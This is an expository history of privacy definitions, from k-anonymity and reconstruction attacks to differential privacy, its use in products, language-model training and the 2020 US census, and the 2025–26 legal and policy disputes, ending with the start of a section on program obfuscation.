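In 1997 Latanya Sweeney showed that deleting names, the obvious safeguard, does little to protect the people in published data. She found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in a set of hospital data that had no names. The data included each patient's postcode, date of birth and sex, which she matched against a public list of voters.

Columns like these are *quasi-identifiers*, which Reuben (2022) defines in *Privacy Technologies II* as attributes that aren't sensitive but may identify someone in combination. Sweeney's 2002 remedy, *k-anonymity*, requires every combination of quasi-identifier values in a table to appear in at least k rows. Publishers achieve this by making entries vaguer, such as by replacing the age 28 with 20–29. An attacker who knows Alice's age and postcode can then trace her only to a group of at least k people.

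But the attacker may not need to find Alice's exact row. If everyone in her group has cancer, the attacker learns that she does too. In 2006 Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues responded with *l-diversity*, which in its simplest form requires each group to contain at least l different values of the sensitive attribute.

A group with different sensitive values can still reveal a lot about its members. Suppose 1% of the people in a table carry a virus, but Alice's group has five carriers and five non-carriers. The group is 2-diverse, yet anyone who knows that Alice is in it will raise their estimate of the chance that she is a carrier from 1% to 50%. In 2007 Ninghui Li, Tiancheng Li and Suresh Venkatasubramanian proposed *t-closeness* to prevent this. It requires the mix of sensitive values in each group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table.

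All three definitions are conditions on a single table, and people appear in more than one. Suppose Alice, who is 28, has visited two hospitals about the same illness, and they publish these tables:

| Hospital A: age | Hospital A: illness | Hospital B: age | Hospital B: illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | Asthma | 25–34 | Diabetes |
| 20–29 | Diabetes | 25–34 | Hepatitis |
| 20–29 | Flu | 25–34 | Ulcer |

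Each hospital's table is 3-anonymous and 3-diverse, and satisfies t-closeness with t = 0 because its only group is the whole table. From either table alone, someone who knows Alice's age and which hospitals she visited can only narrow her illness to three possibilities. But diabetes is the only illness in both tables, so Alice must have it. Srivatsava Ganta, Shiva Kasiviswanathan and Adam Smith published *composition attacks* of this kind in 2008.

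The definitions also rely on the publisher to know which columns an attacker could use. Netflix once released film ratings without names, and Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched them with ratings that people had posted publicly on the film site IMDb. *The Privacy of Secured Computations* (Smith, 2015) reports that four films were enough, on average, to single out a user. Any column can be an identifier for an attacker who already knows what is in it, even one that doesn't look like an identifier, such as film ratings.

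Making records vaguer can itself leak information. In one example from Cohen (2024), in *Crypto & Law (part 1)*, a publisher makes three people's postcodes, 91011, 91301 and 91640, identical by keeping only the first two digits. If the publisher never hides more than necessary, a reader can infer that the three postcodes don't all share a third digit. Cohen proves that for some kinds of data an attacker can use such clues to write, for every row at once, a description that fits exactly one person. The descriptions have to be very specific to count as an attack, because anyone can single somebody out by luck. For example, in a group of 365 people, "born on 16 March" fits exactly one person about 37% of the time.

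In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues called k-anonymity a "syntactic" condition. K-anonymity restricts the form of the published table but doesn't directly limit what a reader can work out from it. A rule that ciphertexts must contain no English words would have the same weakness.

### Too many accurate answers

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, found a limit on how well releasing only totals can protect against these attacks, whatever method the publisher uses. Their database holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether they have a certain disease. An analyst can name any set of people and ask how many of them have a 1, and the curator (whoever holds the data) gives an answer that may be slightly wrong.

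Suppose the curator answers this question for every possible set, always to within E of the truth. The attacker looks for any list of n bits that agrees with all the answers to within E. Such a list exists, because the real database is one. Call the attacker's list c and the real database d, and consider the set of people who have a 1 in d but a 0 in c. The true count for this set is its size, and the count in c is zero. Both are within E of the curator's answer, so the set has at most 2E members. The same bound holds for people with a 0 in d and a 1 in c, so c is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and answers accurate to within 5, the attacker recovers at least 98% of the database.

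Nobody can ask 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions, but Dinur and Nissim's main result was an efficient attack that works whenever the errors are well below √n. In the version that Smith describes, the attacker needs answers to slightly more than 4n random questions. For a million people, that means about four million answers with errors well below 1,000. It makes no difference how the curator chooses the errors. (The US Census Bureau later reconstructed much of its own data from its published tables, as Wagh, Machanavajjhala and colleagues (2020) recount in *DP-Cryptography*.)

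The attack needs many answers, so a curator might prevent it by giving fewer. Dinur and Nissim, soon joined by Cynthia Dwork, showed that if the number of questions is well below n, the curator can protect individuals with noise smaller than √n. Statisticians lose little accuracy as a result, because if the database is a random sample of some population, sampling error already throws its counts off by about √n.

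### Why no useful database can meet Dalenius's standard

Dwork, who had earlier helped to define non-malleable encryption, then proved with Moni Naor that no useful release of data, even one that answers very few questions, can meet Dalenius's standard.

Suppose the radio presenter Terry Gross considers her exact height private, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That remark is of little use alone, but with the database the attacker can work out her height. So the attacker learns something about Gross from the database even if she isn't in it. *Cynthia Dwork and a Brilliant Idea* (2015) adds a more everyday case. Someone mentions that a man gave twice the average donation to a charity. The charity then publishes its total and its number of donors, as charities often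 do, and anyone who heard the remark can work out his gift.

Dwork and Naor (2010) gave a full proof in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that this can happen with any useful release. A one-bit example shows the central idea. A hospital is about to publish whether most of its patients smoke, and outsiders think yes and no are equally likely. An informant who has seen the data tells the attacker only whether the answer to that question matches the answer to "does Alice have cancer?" The attacker learns nothing about Alice from the hint until the hospital publishes its statistic, which then reveals whether she has cancer. This is Shannon's two-key cipher for one-word answers, with the published statistic as the key.

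Real statistics are more predictable than coin tosses, so the proof uses a *randomness extractor*, an algorithm that turns a long, partly predictable string into a shorter one that is almost uniformly random. If the curator adds noise, the informant can't know exactly which answers the attacker will see. Dwork and Naor therefore use a *fuzzy extractor*, which recovers the same key from any string close enough to the original, so the attack still works as long as the noisy answers are reasonably accurate.

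This result doesn't apply to encryption, because a ciphertext is useless to an eavesdropper, and even an informant who knows the message can't predict the ciphertext. The recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. With a database, the legitimate reader and the attacker may be the same person, so any information that helps the reader also helps the attacker.

Dwork and Naor didn't want anyone to give up on protecting data, and they admitted that their informant was arguably contrived. But ordinary research violates Dalenius's standard without any informant. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an employer who knows that an applicant smokes learns that the applicant has a higher risk of cancer, whether or not the applicant took part in the study. The only way to prevent this inference is to suppress the finding.

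Dwork and Frank McSherry drew a different conclusion from these examples. Gross loses her privacy whether or not she is in the database, so taking part can't have caused the harm. They therefore promised people that any consequence of the release would have been almost as likely without their data, instead of promising that nobody would learn anything about them.

### The definition

Two databases are *neighbours* if they are identical except that one contains one extra person. Let M be a *mechanism*, meaning a randomised algorithm that takes a database and produces the output to be published. M is *ε-differentially private* if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

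Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S],

where exp(ε) means e raised to the power ε, and the only randomness is in M itself.

The privacy-loss parameter ε is a fixed number here, whereas in the encryption definitions it was a negligible function. The inequality holds in both directions, because x and x′ can swap places. If ε = 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.105, so adding or removing one person can't make any outcome more than about 10.5% more likely. Suppose an insurer reads a study before deciding whether to cover Gross, and would refuse her with probability 20% if the study left out her data. With her data in the study, that probability is at most about 22.1%.

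Dwork, McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition in 2006 under the name "ε-indistinguishability". Michael Schroeder suggested the name "differential privacy". Their version compares databases that differ in one person's record, while the definition above compares databases with and without that person. Changing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a mechanism that meets the definition above with parameter ε meets the 2006 paper's version with at most 2ε.

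Smith points out that it makes no sense to call a particular output private. If a hospital announces that it has 312 diabetic patients, nobody can tell from the number whether the announcement satisfies the definition. That depends on what else the hospital might have announced, and with what probabilities. The mechanism also has to be random, because a deterministic one that gives different answers for two databases must give different answers for two neighbours on the way from one to the other. The answer for the first neighbour then has probability 1 with that database and 0 with the second.

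Cryptographers would normally measure the difference between the two probabilities and require it to be negligible, but neither choice works here. Replacing one record at a time turns any database of n people into any other in at most n steps. If each step changes the probability of any outcome by at most δ, all the steps together change it by at most nδ. If δ is much smaller than 1/n, the output is almost the same whatever the data, so nobody can learn much from it.

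So a useful mechanism must allow replacing one person's record to change the output probabilities by at least roughly 1/n. If we measured these changes as differences, the curator would be allowed to pick one person at random and publish their entire record. Replacing Alice's record affects the output only if the curator picks Alice, which has probability 1/n, but somebody loses their privacy every time. Measuring the change as a ratio rules this out, because the output "Alice has cancer" has positive probability if that is in Alice's record and zero probability if it isn't.

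### Two mechanisms

The oldest differentially private mechanism, *randomised response*, predates the definition by forty years. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. In a common version, you toss a coin in private before answering. If it lands heads, you tell the truth. If it lands tails, you toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. You therefore give the true answer with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾.

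Someone who has used drugs says "yes" with probability ¾, and someone who hasn't does so with probability ¼. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, as do those for "no", so changing one person's true answer changes the probability of any set of survey results by a factor of at most 3. This gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can be sure from a "yes" that a person has used drugs, but the survey can still estimate how many people have. If a fraction p of people have used drugs, the expected fraction of "yes" answers is ¼ + p/2. If 40% say "yes", the best estimate of p is 30%.

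Randomised response produces a noisy total because each person adds their own noise. With 1,000 people, the estimated number of drug users has a standard deviation of about 27, which grows with the square root of the number of people. A trusted curator can give a much more accurate estimate by counting the true answers first and adding noise once.

For this, Dwork and colleagues used the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical distribution with a sharp peak at zero. With scale b, its density at y is

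h(y) = (1/2b) · exp(−|y|/b).

One person changes a count by at most 1, so the right scale for the noise is 1/ε. For ε = 0.1, the curator adds noise of scale 10, and the noisy count is off by 10 on average and by less than 30 about 95% of the time.

Suppose the true count is 312 with Alice and 311 without her. A published value of 320 requires noise of 8 in the first case and 9 in the second, and the two densities differ by a factor of exp(0.1). The distances from any published value to 312 and 311 differ by at most 1, so the ratio of the densities is at most exp(0.1). Adding up the densities over any set of outputs gives the inequality in the definition.

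The noise is the same size whether the database covers a village or a country. At ε = ln 3, which allows a fair comparison with randomised response, its standard deviation is about 1.3, compared with 27 for the survey of 1,000 people. To get this accuracy, people have to trust the curator with their real answers.

For other numerical statistics, the curator sets the scale to S/ε, where S is the *sensitivity*, the most that one person can change the result. Sensitivity is often smaller than it looks. Suppose a curator publishes the population of each of the 50 US states. Adding one person to the database changes only one of the counts, so it is enough to add noise of scale 1/ε to each, rather than the 50/ε required if they were treated as 50 separate counts. Nissim and Smith were the first to notice this about tables of counts, and Dwork writes that the example was pivotal in convincing her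 that the approach would work.

### Post-processing and composition

The attackers in the earlier examples analysed published data and combined it with other data. The revised version of *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) includes two short proofs that limit what either method can achieve against a differentially private release.

**Post-processing.** Let M be ε-differentially private, and let g be any calculation that someone performs on the output without looking at the data again. For any set T of results, let S be the set of outputs that g turns into a result in T. Then

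Pr[g(M(x)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] = exp(ε) · Pr[g(M(x′)) ∈ T].

If g is randomised, this holds for each outcome of its random choices, and so it holds on average. Further analysis of the output therefore cannot weaken the guarantee.

**Composition.** Let M₁ be ε₁-differentially private and M₂ be ε₂-differentially private, with independent randomness. The probability of seeing output a from the first and b from the second is

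Pr[M₁(x) = a] · Pr[M₂(x) = b] ≤ exp(ε₁) · Pr[M₁(x′) = a] · exp(ε₂) · Pr[M₂(x′) = b].

The right-hand side is exp(ε₁ + ε₂) times the probability of seeing the same pair with x′. Summing over the pairs in any set shows that the two mechanisms together are (ε₁ + ε₂)-differentially private. The analyst may choose M₂ after seeing a, because the bound on the second factor holds for every value of a.

If Alice's two hospitals had each published ε-differentially private statistics, the combined release would have been 2ε-differentially private, even if neither hospital knew about the other. Their k-anonymous tables limited what someone could learn from either table alone, but not what someone could learn from both.

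Privacy loss accumulates with each answer. An analyst who asks for the same count 100 times, at ε = 0.1 each, can average the answers and get an estimate with a standard deviation of only 1.4. The total ε is then 10, which gives a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, and so guarantees very little. A curator can prevent this by fixing a total in advance, called a *privacy budget*, and refusing further questions when it runs out. Dinur and Nissim's attack shows that even a better definition would need some such limit.

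A similar calculation gives the guarantee for a group. Removing a household of five takes five steps between neighbouring datasets, so the guarantee for the household is 5ε. Protection weakens as groups get larger, as it must if the statistics are to reveal anything about the population.

### What an attacker can come to believe

The definition compares the probabilities of outputs, but people who hand over their data care about what others will conclude about them. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2006 that limiting one is equivalent to limiting the other for an *informed* attacker, who already knows every record except Alice's.

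Suppose this attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that Alice has a certain disease, and then sees the output t. By Bayes' theorem,

Pr[disease | t] / Pr[disease] = Pr[t | disease] / Pr[t].

The attacker knows everyone else's record, so only two databases are possible, and they differ only in Alice's record. Suppose changing one record can alter the probability of t by a factor of at most exp(ε). Pr[t] is a weighted average of the probabilities of t under the two databases, so it is within that factor of Pr[t | disease]. With ε = 0.1, the attacker's 10% estimate can't rise above about 11% or fall below about 9%.

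The converse is also true. If a mechanism breaks the limit, some output t is more than exp(ε) times as likely with the first database as with the second. When an attacker who is almost certain that the second database is the real one sees t, their small belief in the first grows by nearly the full ratio, which exceeds exp(ε).

An attacker who knows less may change their mind by much more. Someone who knows that Alice smokes, but not that smoking is linked to lung disease, may learn of the link from a differentially private study and become far more worried about Alice. The informed attacker could have found the link in everyone else's records. The definition guarantees that any attacker, whatever they already know, would have drawn almost the same conclusions, with almost the same probabilities, if Alice had stayed out of the study. Whether that is enough depends on what Alice wanted to keep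 private. Smith, who helped write the definition, lists its failure to protect sensitive facts about whole populations under the heading "Features or bugs?"

This work borrowed heavily from semantic security. The earlier papers by Dinur, Nissim, Dwork and others had defined privacy by what an attacker learns, and proved it by showing that two databases were hard to tell apart. Dwork and colleagues made this indistinguishability the definition and proved that it implied the earlier one. Cryptographers had made the same change in the 1980s when they adopted the two-message test.

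They also gave a version with a simulator, which receives the database without Alice's record and has to reproduce whatever the attacker sees, to within a factor of exp(ε). If the mechanism is differentially private, the simulator can do this by running it on the records it has. Conversely, if such a simulator exists, the outputs with and without Alice's record are each within a factor of exp(ε) of the simulation, and so within a factor of exp(2ε) of each other.

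The new definition is stronger than semantic security in that it places no limit on the attacker's computing power. But it is also weaker, because a curator can't make ε negligible without making the statistics useless, while an encryption scheme can make an eavesdropper's advantage negligible by using longer keys. Dwork and colleagues treated how much privacy to give up as a policy question.

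## 2006–2026: Differential privacy in products, law and the census

The definition of differential privacy doesn't specify ε or what counts as one person's data, so anyone who uses it must choose both. The second choice matters because the guarantee covers a change to only one record.

Suppose a phone reports its owner's favourite emoji every day with ε = 1. The privacy loss is at most 1 if a record means one report, but if a record means everything the owner sends in a year, composition only guarantees a loss of at most 365. A company will prefer to advertise the smaller figure.

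The mathematics doesn't determine the right value for ε either. In 2019 Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed people deploying differential privacy and found no agreed way of choosing ε. They proposed a public register where organisations would disclose the values they use.

### Looser versions of the definition

The 2006 definition also greatly overestimates the privacy lost over repeated questions. Adding up the ε of each answer assumes that every answer is as revealing as possible and that they all suggest the same thing about whether Alice is in the data. In practice, some answers will suggest that she is and others that she isn't, and these mostly cancel out.

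Dwork and four colleagues had already published a looser version in 2006. It adds a small number δ to the inequality:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Roughly, δ is the probability that the limit set by ε fails. It has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people. Otherwise the definition would again allow a curator to publish one person's record at random, as Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues point out in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022).

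Dwork and Guy Rothblum introduced *concentrated* differential privacy in 2016 to rule out such failures while still allowing for the cancellation. In the variant by Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke, a mechanism has privacy loss ρ if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every α > 1,

D_α(M(x) ‖ M(x′)) ≤ ρα.

Here D_α is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. As α grows, the divergence gives more weight to outputs that are much more likely with one database than with the other. Ilya Mironov's *Rényi differential privacy* (2017) limits this divergence at particular values of α.

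The values of ρ simply add up. An answer with ε = 0.1 has ρ of at most ε²/2 = 0.005, so a hundred have at most 0.5. A total can then be turned back into the more familiar parameters with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

With δ at one in a million, the bound on total privacy loss for the hundred answers is 5.8 instead of 10. The noise is exactly the same, but the loss is calculated more tightly.

Damien Desfontaines and Balázs Pejó counted about 200 variants of differential privacy in a survey published in 2020. The ones that engineers use are easier to relate to each other than the definitions of key exchange. Any mechanism that meets the 2006 definition also meets the concentrated one, which implies the version with δ, and all three survive post-processing and composition. Many of the remaining variants change which databases count as neighbours, or assume an attacker who knows less, so they give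 different guarantees and no formula converts one into another.

### Browsers, phones and language models

Google's RAPPOR, published in 2014, used randomised response to learn which homepages Chrome users had, partly to spot software that was changing them without permission. The browser turned the homepage's address into a pattern of 128 bits, at most two of them set to 1. It kept each bit with probability ¼ and otherwise replaced it with the result of a coin toss. It stored this noisy pattern permanently and added fresh noise for each report.

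Two homepages can differ in at most four bits, and each bit changes the odds by a factor of at most 5/3. That gives ε = 4 ln(5/3), or about 2.0, however many reports the browser sends about the same homepage. A single report has an ε of about 0.5. Without the stored pattern, Google could have averaged away the noise over time.

Apple began using differential privacy in 2016 without publishing its parameters. Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova (one of RAPPOR's designers) and colleagues worked them out by examining the software on a Mac. They reported in 2017 that each piece of data had an ε of 1 or 2, but that the system allowed a total of 16 across four uses and renewed that allowance every day. Apple objected to adding up different kinds of data, which it said it did not link to one another. That may be a good reason to trust Apple, but the definition of differential privacy does not take it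 into account. Apple has since published its settings.

To train a language model with differential privacy, engineers usually follow a method that Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. At each training step, the method calculates the change that each example would make to the model, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, adds the changes together, and adds Gaussian noise to the total. Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, from scratch, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google found no detectable memorisation of the training text, but the model performed only about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

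In VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not a person. If someone's phone number appears in 50 sequences, the guarantee for that phone number is far weaker than ε = 2.

In March 2025 NIST published Special Publication 800-226, a guide to evaluating claims like these. It treats ε and the unit of privacy as a pair, and puts them at the top of a pyramid that also includes the algorithm, the security of the software and who sees the raw data. Buyers can use the guide to work out what to ask a vendor, but it doesn't set a maximum ε, so they have to judge for themselves which answers are acceptable.

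### The Bureau attacks its own census

For the 2010 census, the US Census Bureau protected confidentiality mainly by swapping some households' records between places before making its tables. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), the Bureau decided in 2017 that such methods would not protect the next census against known attacks.

The Census Bureau's main evidence was an attack on its own data. Its researchers treated the published 2010 tables as a set of equations and solved them to produce a record for each of 308.7 million people, with their block (the smallest census area), sex, age, race and ethnicity. The records matched the confidential ones exactly for 46% of the population, or 71% if an age could be wrong by a year. They then matched the records against commercial databases to attach names, and correctly identified 52 million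 people, or 17%.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, demographers at the University of Minnesota, compared the Bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. A block may have dozens of residents, so a made-up person will often match one of them by chance. In their simulation, a random age and sex matched someone on the block just over half the time. When they also gave each made-up person the block's most common race and ethnicity, about 41% matched a resident on all four characteristics, not far below the Bureau's 46%. They concluded that the experiment had not demonstrated a credible threat.

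The critics were right that the headline figure needed a baseline, but guessing the most common race on a block only works for people in the majority. On a block with 19 white residents and one Asian resident, that guess is right for 95% of residents but wrong for the Asian resident. The Bureau's researchers responded in 2023 by showing that an attacker could use the published tables to verify that every record was correct in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. In those blocks, the attacker could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from the majority with 95% accuracy. Chance doesn't explain that result, though it concerns far fewer people than the headline figure seemed to.

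### Choosing epsilon for a country

The 2020 system, TopDown, adds noise to counts for the nation, the states, the counties and so on down to blocks. Each block has 2,016 combinations of characteristics, which makes nearly 12 billion counts in all. TopDown then adjusts the noisy counts, from the nation down, to make them whole numbers, never negative, and consistent with one another.

This adjustment is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but it introduces bias. If nobody in a block belongs to some group, the published count can only be right or too high. Abowd and colleagues found that small blocks came out slightly too large on average and large ones slightly too small. When they ran the final settings on 2010 data, county populations were off by an average of 1.75 people and block populations by 4.85.

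The Bureau's policy committee set an accuracy target first, then chose a privacy loss that would meet it. In at least 95% of areas, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within five percentage points of the truth. In experiments, ρ = 1.095 was enough. Demographers, tribal governments and others then asked for more accurate figures, and the committee raised the total ρ to 2.63.

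In June 2021 the Census Bureau (2021) announced its privacy-loss budget as ε = 19.61, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing. On its own, this is a very weak guarantee. Since exp(19.61) is about 328 million, it allows some outputs to be 328 million times as likely with one version of Alice's record as with another.

The announced figure is somewhat too high because the Bureau converted the two parts separately and then added the results. If we add the two values of ρ first and then apply the formula above with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, we get an ε of about 18.2 and a factor of about 80 million. Even experts had trouble interpreting the parameters. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) includes a note that its text was revised after an early release to remove a claim about what the parameters implied for likelihood ratios.

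The total also doesn't show how the Bureau divided it. Only 4% of the ρ for people went to block-level counts. If an attacker knows which small group of blocks Alice lives in and wants to find her block, only the block-level counts help, and for those ε is about 3.2, a factor of 24. Her race affects counts at every level, so it gets less protection than her block does.

The Bureau published state populations without noise, because they determine seats in Congress, and did the same for the number of housing units in each block. An exact count amounts to an infinite ε, so Abowd and colleagues left these figures out of their privacy-loss accounting. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the effects on redistricting, called the system's overall privacy guarantees "poorly understood". A file of demographic and housing tables published in 2023 had its own settings, which added to the total privacy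 loss.

### From Alabama to the Commerce Department

Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Census Bureau from using differential privacy for redistricting data. A three-judge court declined to block it, and the state later dropped the case. States drew their new voting districts with the noisy figures.

The dispute returned in 2025. In September, *H.R. 5156* (2025), a U.S. House bill mainly about collecting citizenship data, proposed to ban differential privacy at the Bureau six months after enactment and require its director to explain how else it would protect people's answers. A month later, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked the Commerce Department to republish the 2020 results without noise and abandon the method for 2030 (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Calls for Investigation into 2020 Census Miscounts and Data Integrity*, 2025). He was right that the method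 altered the reported populations of voting districts, but he also blamed it for miscounts of whole states, whose published totals had no noise.

America First Legal, a conservative law group, challenged the census's use of differential privacy in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in September 2025. The court ruled in February 2026 that the suit was filed too late. The plaintiffs then changed their complaint to challenge imputation, the statistical method that fills in missing answers. The court dismissed that version in July because the plaintiffs lacked standing and were still too late (*University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce*, 2026). They appealed to the Supreme Court (University of South Florida College Republicans, *Jurisdictional Statement*, 2026). No court in this case ruled on whether differential privacy was a lawful way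 to protect a census.

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, forbids the Census Bureau to use "noise infusion" in any statistical product. The preferred method is *coarsening* (publishing less detail), with *suppression* (withholding figures) allowed as a last resort. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau can't return to the methods it used in 2010.

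The department's stated reason is accuracy. A spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the statistics, but did not respond when asked for examples, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). One odd-looking result, noticed by a reader of a blog post about the order, is the 2020 count of 17 Native Americans in Kiryas Joel, a New York village of Hasidic Jews. Nobody outside the Bureau can tell whether that count reflects actual residents or added noise.

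That post was by Dwork, in *An American privacy emergency*, with six co-signatories, including John Abowd, who led the Bureau's adoption of the method. They have an obvious stake in it, but their main technical argument is easy to check. Suppose a county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The brewery in North Bend and the bottler in South Bend are publicly owned. To protect the four firms, the Bureau publishes only combined numbers of employees:

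| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both firms in North Bend | 17 |
| Both firms in South Bend | 29 |
| Both breweries | 32 |
| Both publicly owned firms | 21 |

Add the last two totals and subtract the South Bend total, and you get 24, which is twice the number of employees at the North Bend brewery. It has 12, and the other three firms follow by subtraction. (The numbers here are invented, but the structure is Dwork's.)

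The order also permits rounding, which would spoil this exact calculation. But Dinur and Nissim's attack works whatever the source of the errors, so rounding can't protect a large set of detailed tables unless it is very coarse. According to Abowd and colleagues, an attacker who knows one suppressed figure can sometimes work out many of the others.

The Bureau must therefore publish less or protect people less. Its leaders said in August that they were not discontinuing any products, according to Hart's report from a statisticians' conference, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reported that they also conceded the order would prevent them from publishing some data. Abowd told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable. The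 Bureau plans to release a sample of its new approach in mid-2027. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census.

Dwork and the other signatories think the department's real motive is political. They quote the Center for Renewing America, a conservative group, which complained that differential privacy makes it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals", meaning their citizenship. Whatever the motive, that complaint fairly describes what the definition is for. The Bureau's critics in Congress and the Commerce Department found no mistake in the definition or its proofs, but people can accept a definition without accepting the trade-offs it requires.

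### Relatives, neighbours and whole populations

In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala objected to the definition itself, arguing that it protects people too little when their data are related. Suppose Bob lives in a household of ten, and a disease is so contagious that either all of them have it or none do. A hospital publishes the number of cases with ε = 0.1. Removing Bob's record changes the count by at most 1, but an attacker only has to tell 0 from 10. The published number can therefore change the odds that Bob is ill by a factor of exp(1), or about 2.7, rather than the 1.1 that ε = 0.1 seemed to guarantee.

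Frank McSherry replied that the attacker learns this from the other nine records, and would have learned almost as much if Bob had stayed out. Dwork and McSherry had made the same argument about Terry Gross's height, so the reply is consistent, but the attacker still learns about Bob. A curator who wants to protect households can choose an ε small enough to protect ten people together.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala later proposed Pufferfish, a framework in which the curator lists the secrets to protect and how records might be related, such as those of people in the same household. But the curator has to guess what attackers believe, and the guarantees don't always compose, so Pufferfish gives up much of what made differential privacy attractive after the failures of k-anonymity.

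Their other warning concerned exact figures. Suppose a curator publishes the exact differences between 100 counts, then publishes each count with independent noise. An attacker can use the differences to turn the noisy counts into 100 estimates of the same number, then average them to remove most of the noise. The exact differences defeat the protection the noise was meant to give, even though each noisy release meets the definition. Both men later co-wrote the TopDown paper, whose exact state and housing totals are a milder case of the same problem.

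Another complaint is that statistics can hurt people even when nobody can identify an individual. In 1942 US officials used tabulations from the 1940 census to find the neighbourhoods where Japanese Americans lived, before interning them. Changing each neighbourhood's count by a few people would not have hindered the officials. Differential privacy can't prevent such uses, and Dwork and Naor's impossibility proof suggests that no definition could while still allowing useful statistics. The remaining protection is to leave sensitive questions off the census. The Bureau has proposed dropping race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, according to Talking Points Memo's *How a Democratic Congress Could Stop the Right-Wing Census Takeover* (2026), though critics see the proposal as an attack on minorities' representation.

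### Turning a legal phrase into a test

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't apply to anonymous information. Under the law, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them, "such as singling out". In 2020 Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim gave that phrase a mathematical definition, which they called *predicate singling out*.

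Let a database contain n records drawn independently from some distribution. The attacker sees the output of a mechanism M and writes a description, or *predicate*, p. The attack succeeds if p fits exactly one record in the database and the probability w that p fits a fresh record from the same distribution is negligible. The condition on w rules out predicates, such as a particular birthday, that could easily fit exactly one record by luck. M prevents predicate singling out if, for every distribution, every attacker succeeds with at most negligible probability.

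Differential privacy passes this test, and the reason is short. Pick any record and replace it with a fresh one before running M. The attacker's description now has nothing to do with the original record, so it fits that record with probability at most w. Putting the original back can raise this probability by a factor of at most exp(ε). Adding up over all n records gives

Pr[p fits some record] ≤ n · exp(ε) · w,

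which is negligible if w is and ε stays fixed.

K-anonymity fails Cohen and Nissim's test because its vaguer entries can still be used to single people out. This result contradicted the EU's data protection advisers, who had written in 2014 that k-anonymity removed the risk of singling out and that differential privacy only might remove it. Cohen and Nissim claimed only that a method must pass the test to count as anonymous under the law. Passing isn't enough, because the test doesn't compose. For instance, publishing one exact count passes, but publishing many exact counts can fail.

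The test is asymptotic, so it also treats every fixed ε the same. For the 2020 redistricting data, n is about 331 million and exp(ε) is about 80 million. The bound is therefore informative only for descriptions that fit fewer than about one person in 26 million billion, but the data have only 12 billion categories.

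## 2001–2021: Impossible and conflicting definitions in program obfuscation and algorithmic fairness

Differential privacy replaced Dalenius's aim, which no useful database can meet. Cryptographers also had to replace a definition in program obfuscation, the task of rewriting a program so that people can run it but can't tell how it works. They proved that the natural definition was impossible to satisfy, and eventually adopted a weaker one that had seemed nearly useless. Researchers who study algorithmic fairness proved that they couldn't satisfy all their definitions at once, but ten years later they still disagree about what to require instead.

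### A program in a sealed box

In 1976 Diffie and Hellman suggested that obfuscation might make public-key encryption possible. You take an ordinary cipher, build your secret key into the encryption program, scramble the program and publish it. Anyone can then encrypt messages to you, but nobody can extract the key and decrypt them. Programmers routinely scramble code, for instance by adding useless variables, but without any proof that this hides anything.

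Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal no more than a sealed box that takes inputs and returns outputs. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), which the researchers first presented in 2001, makes this exact with a simulator. Let C be a program and O(C) its obfuscated version, which must compute the same function and be at most polynomially larger. O is a *virtual black-box* obfuscator if, for every efficient adversary A, there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every C,

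|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S outputs 1 with C in a box]| ≤ ε(|C|),

where |C| is the size of C and ε is negligible. The simulator can try inputs and see the outputs, but it never sees any code.

The adversary A outputs a single bit, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question about the program. If A could output more, it could output the obfuscated program O(C) itself, and the definition would fail because a simulator can't produce a working copy of a program that is too complicated to learn from its answers.

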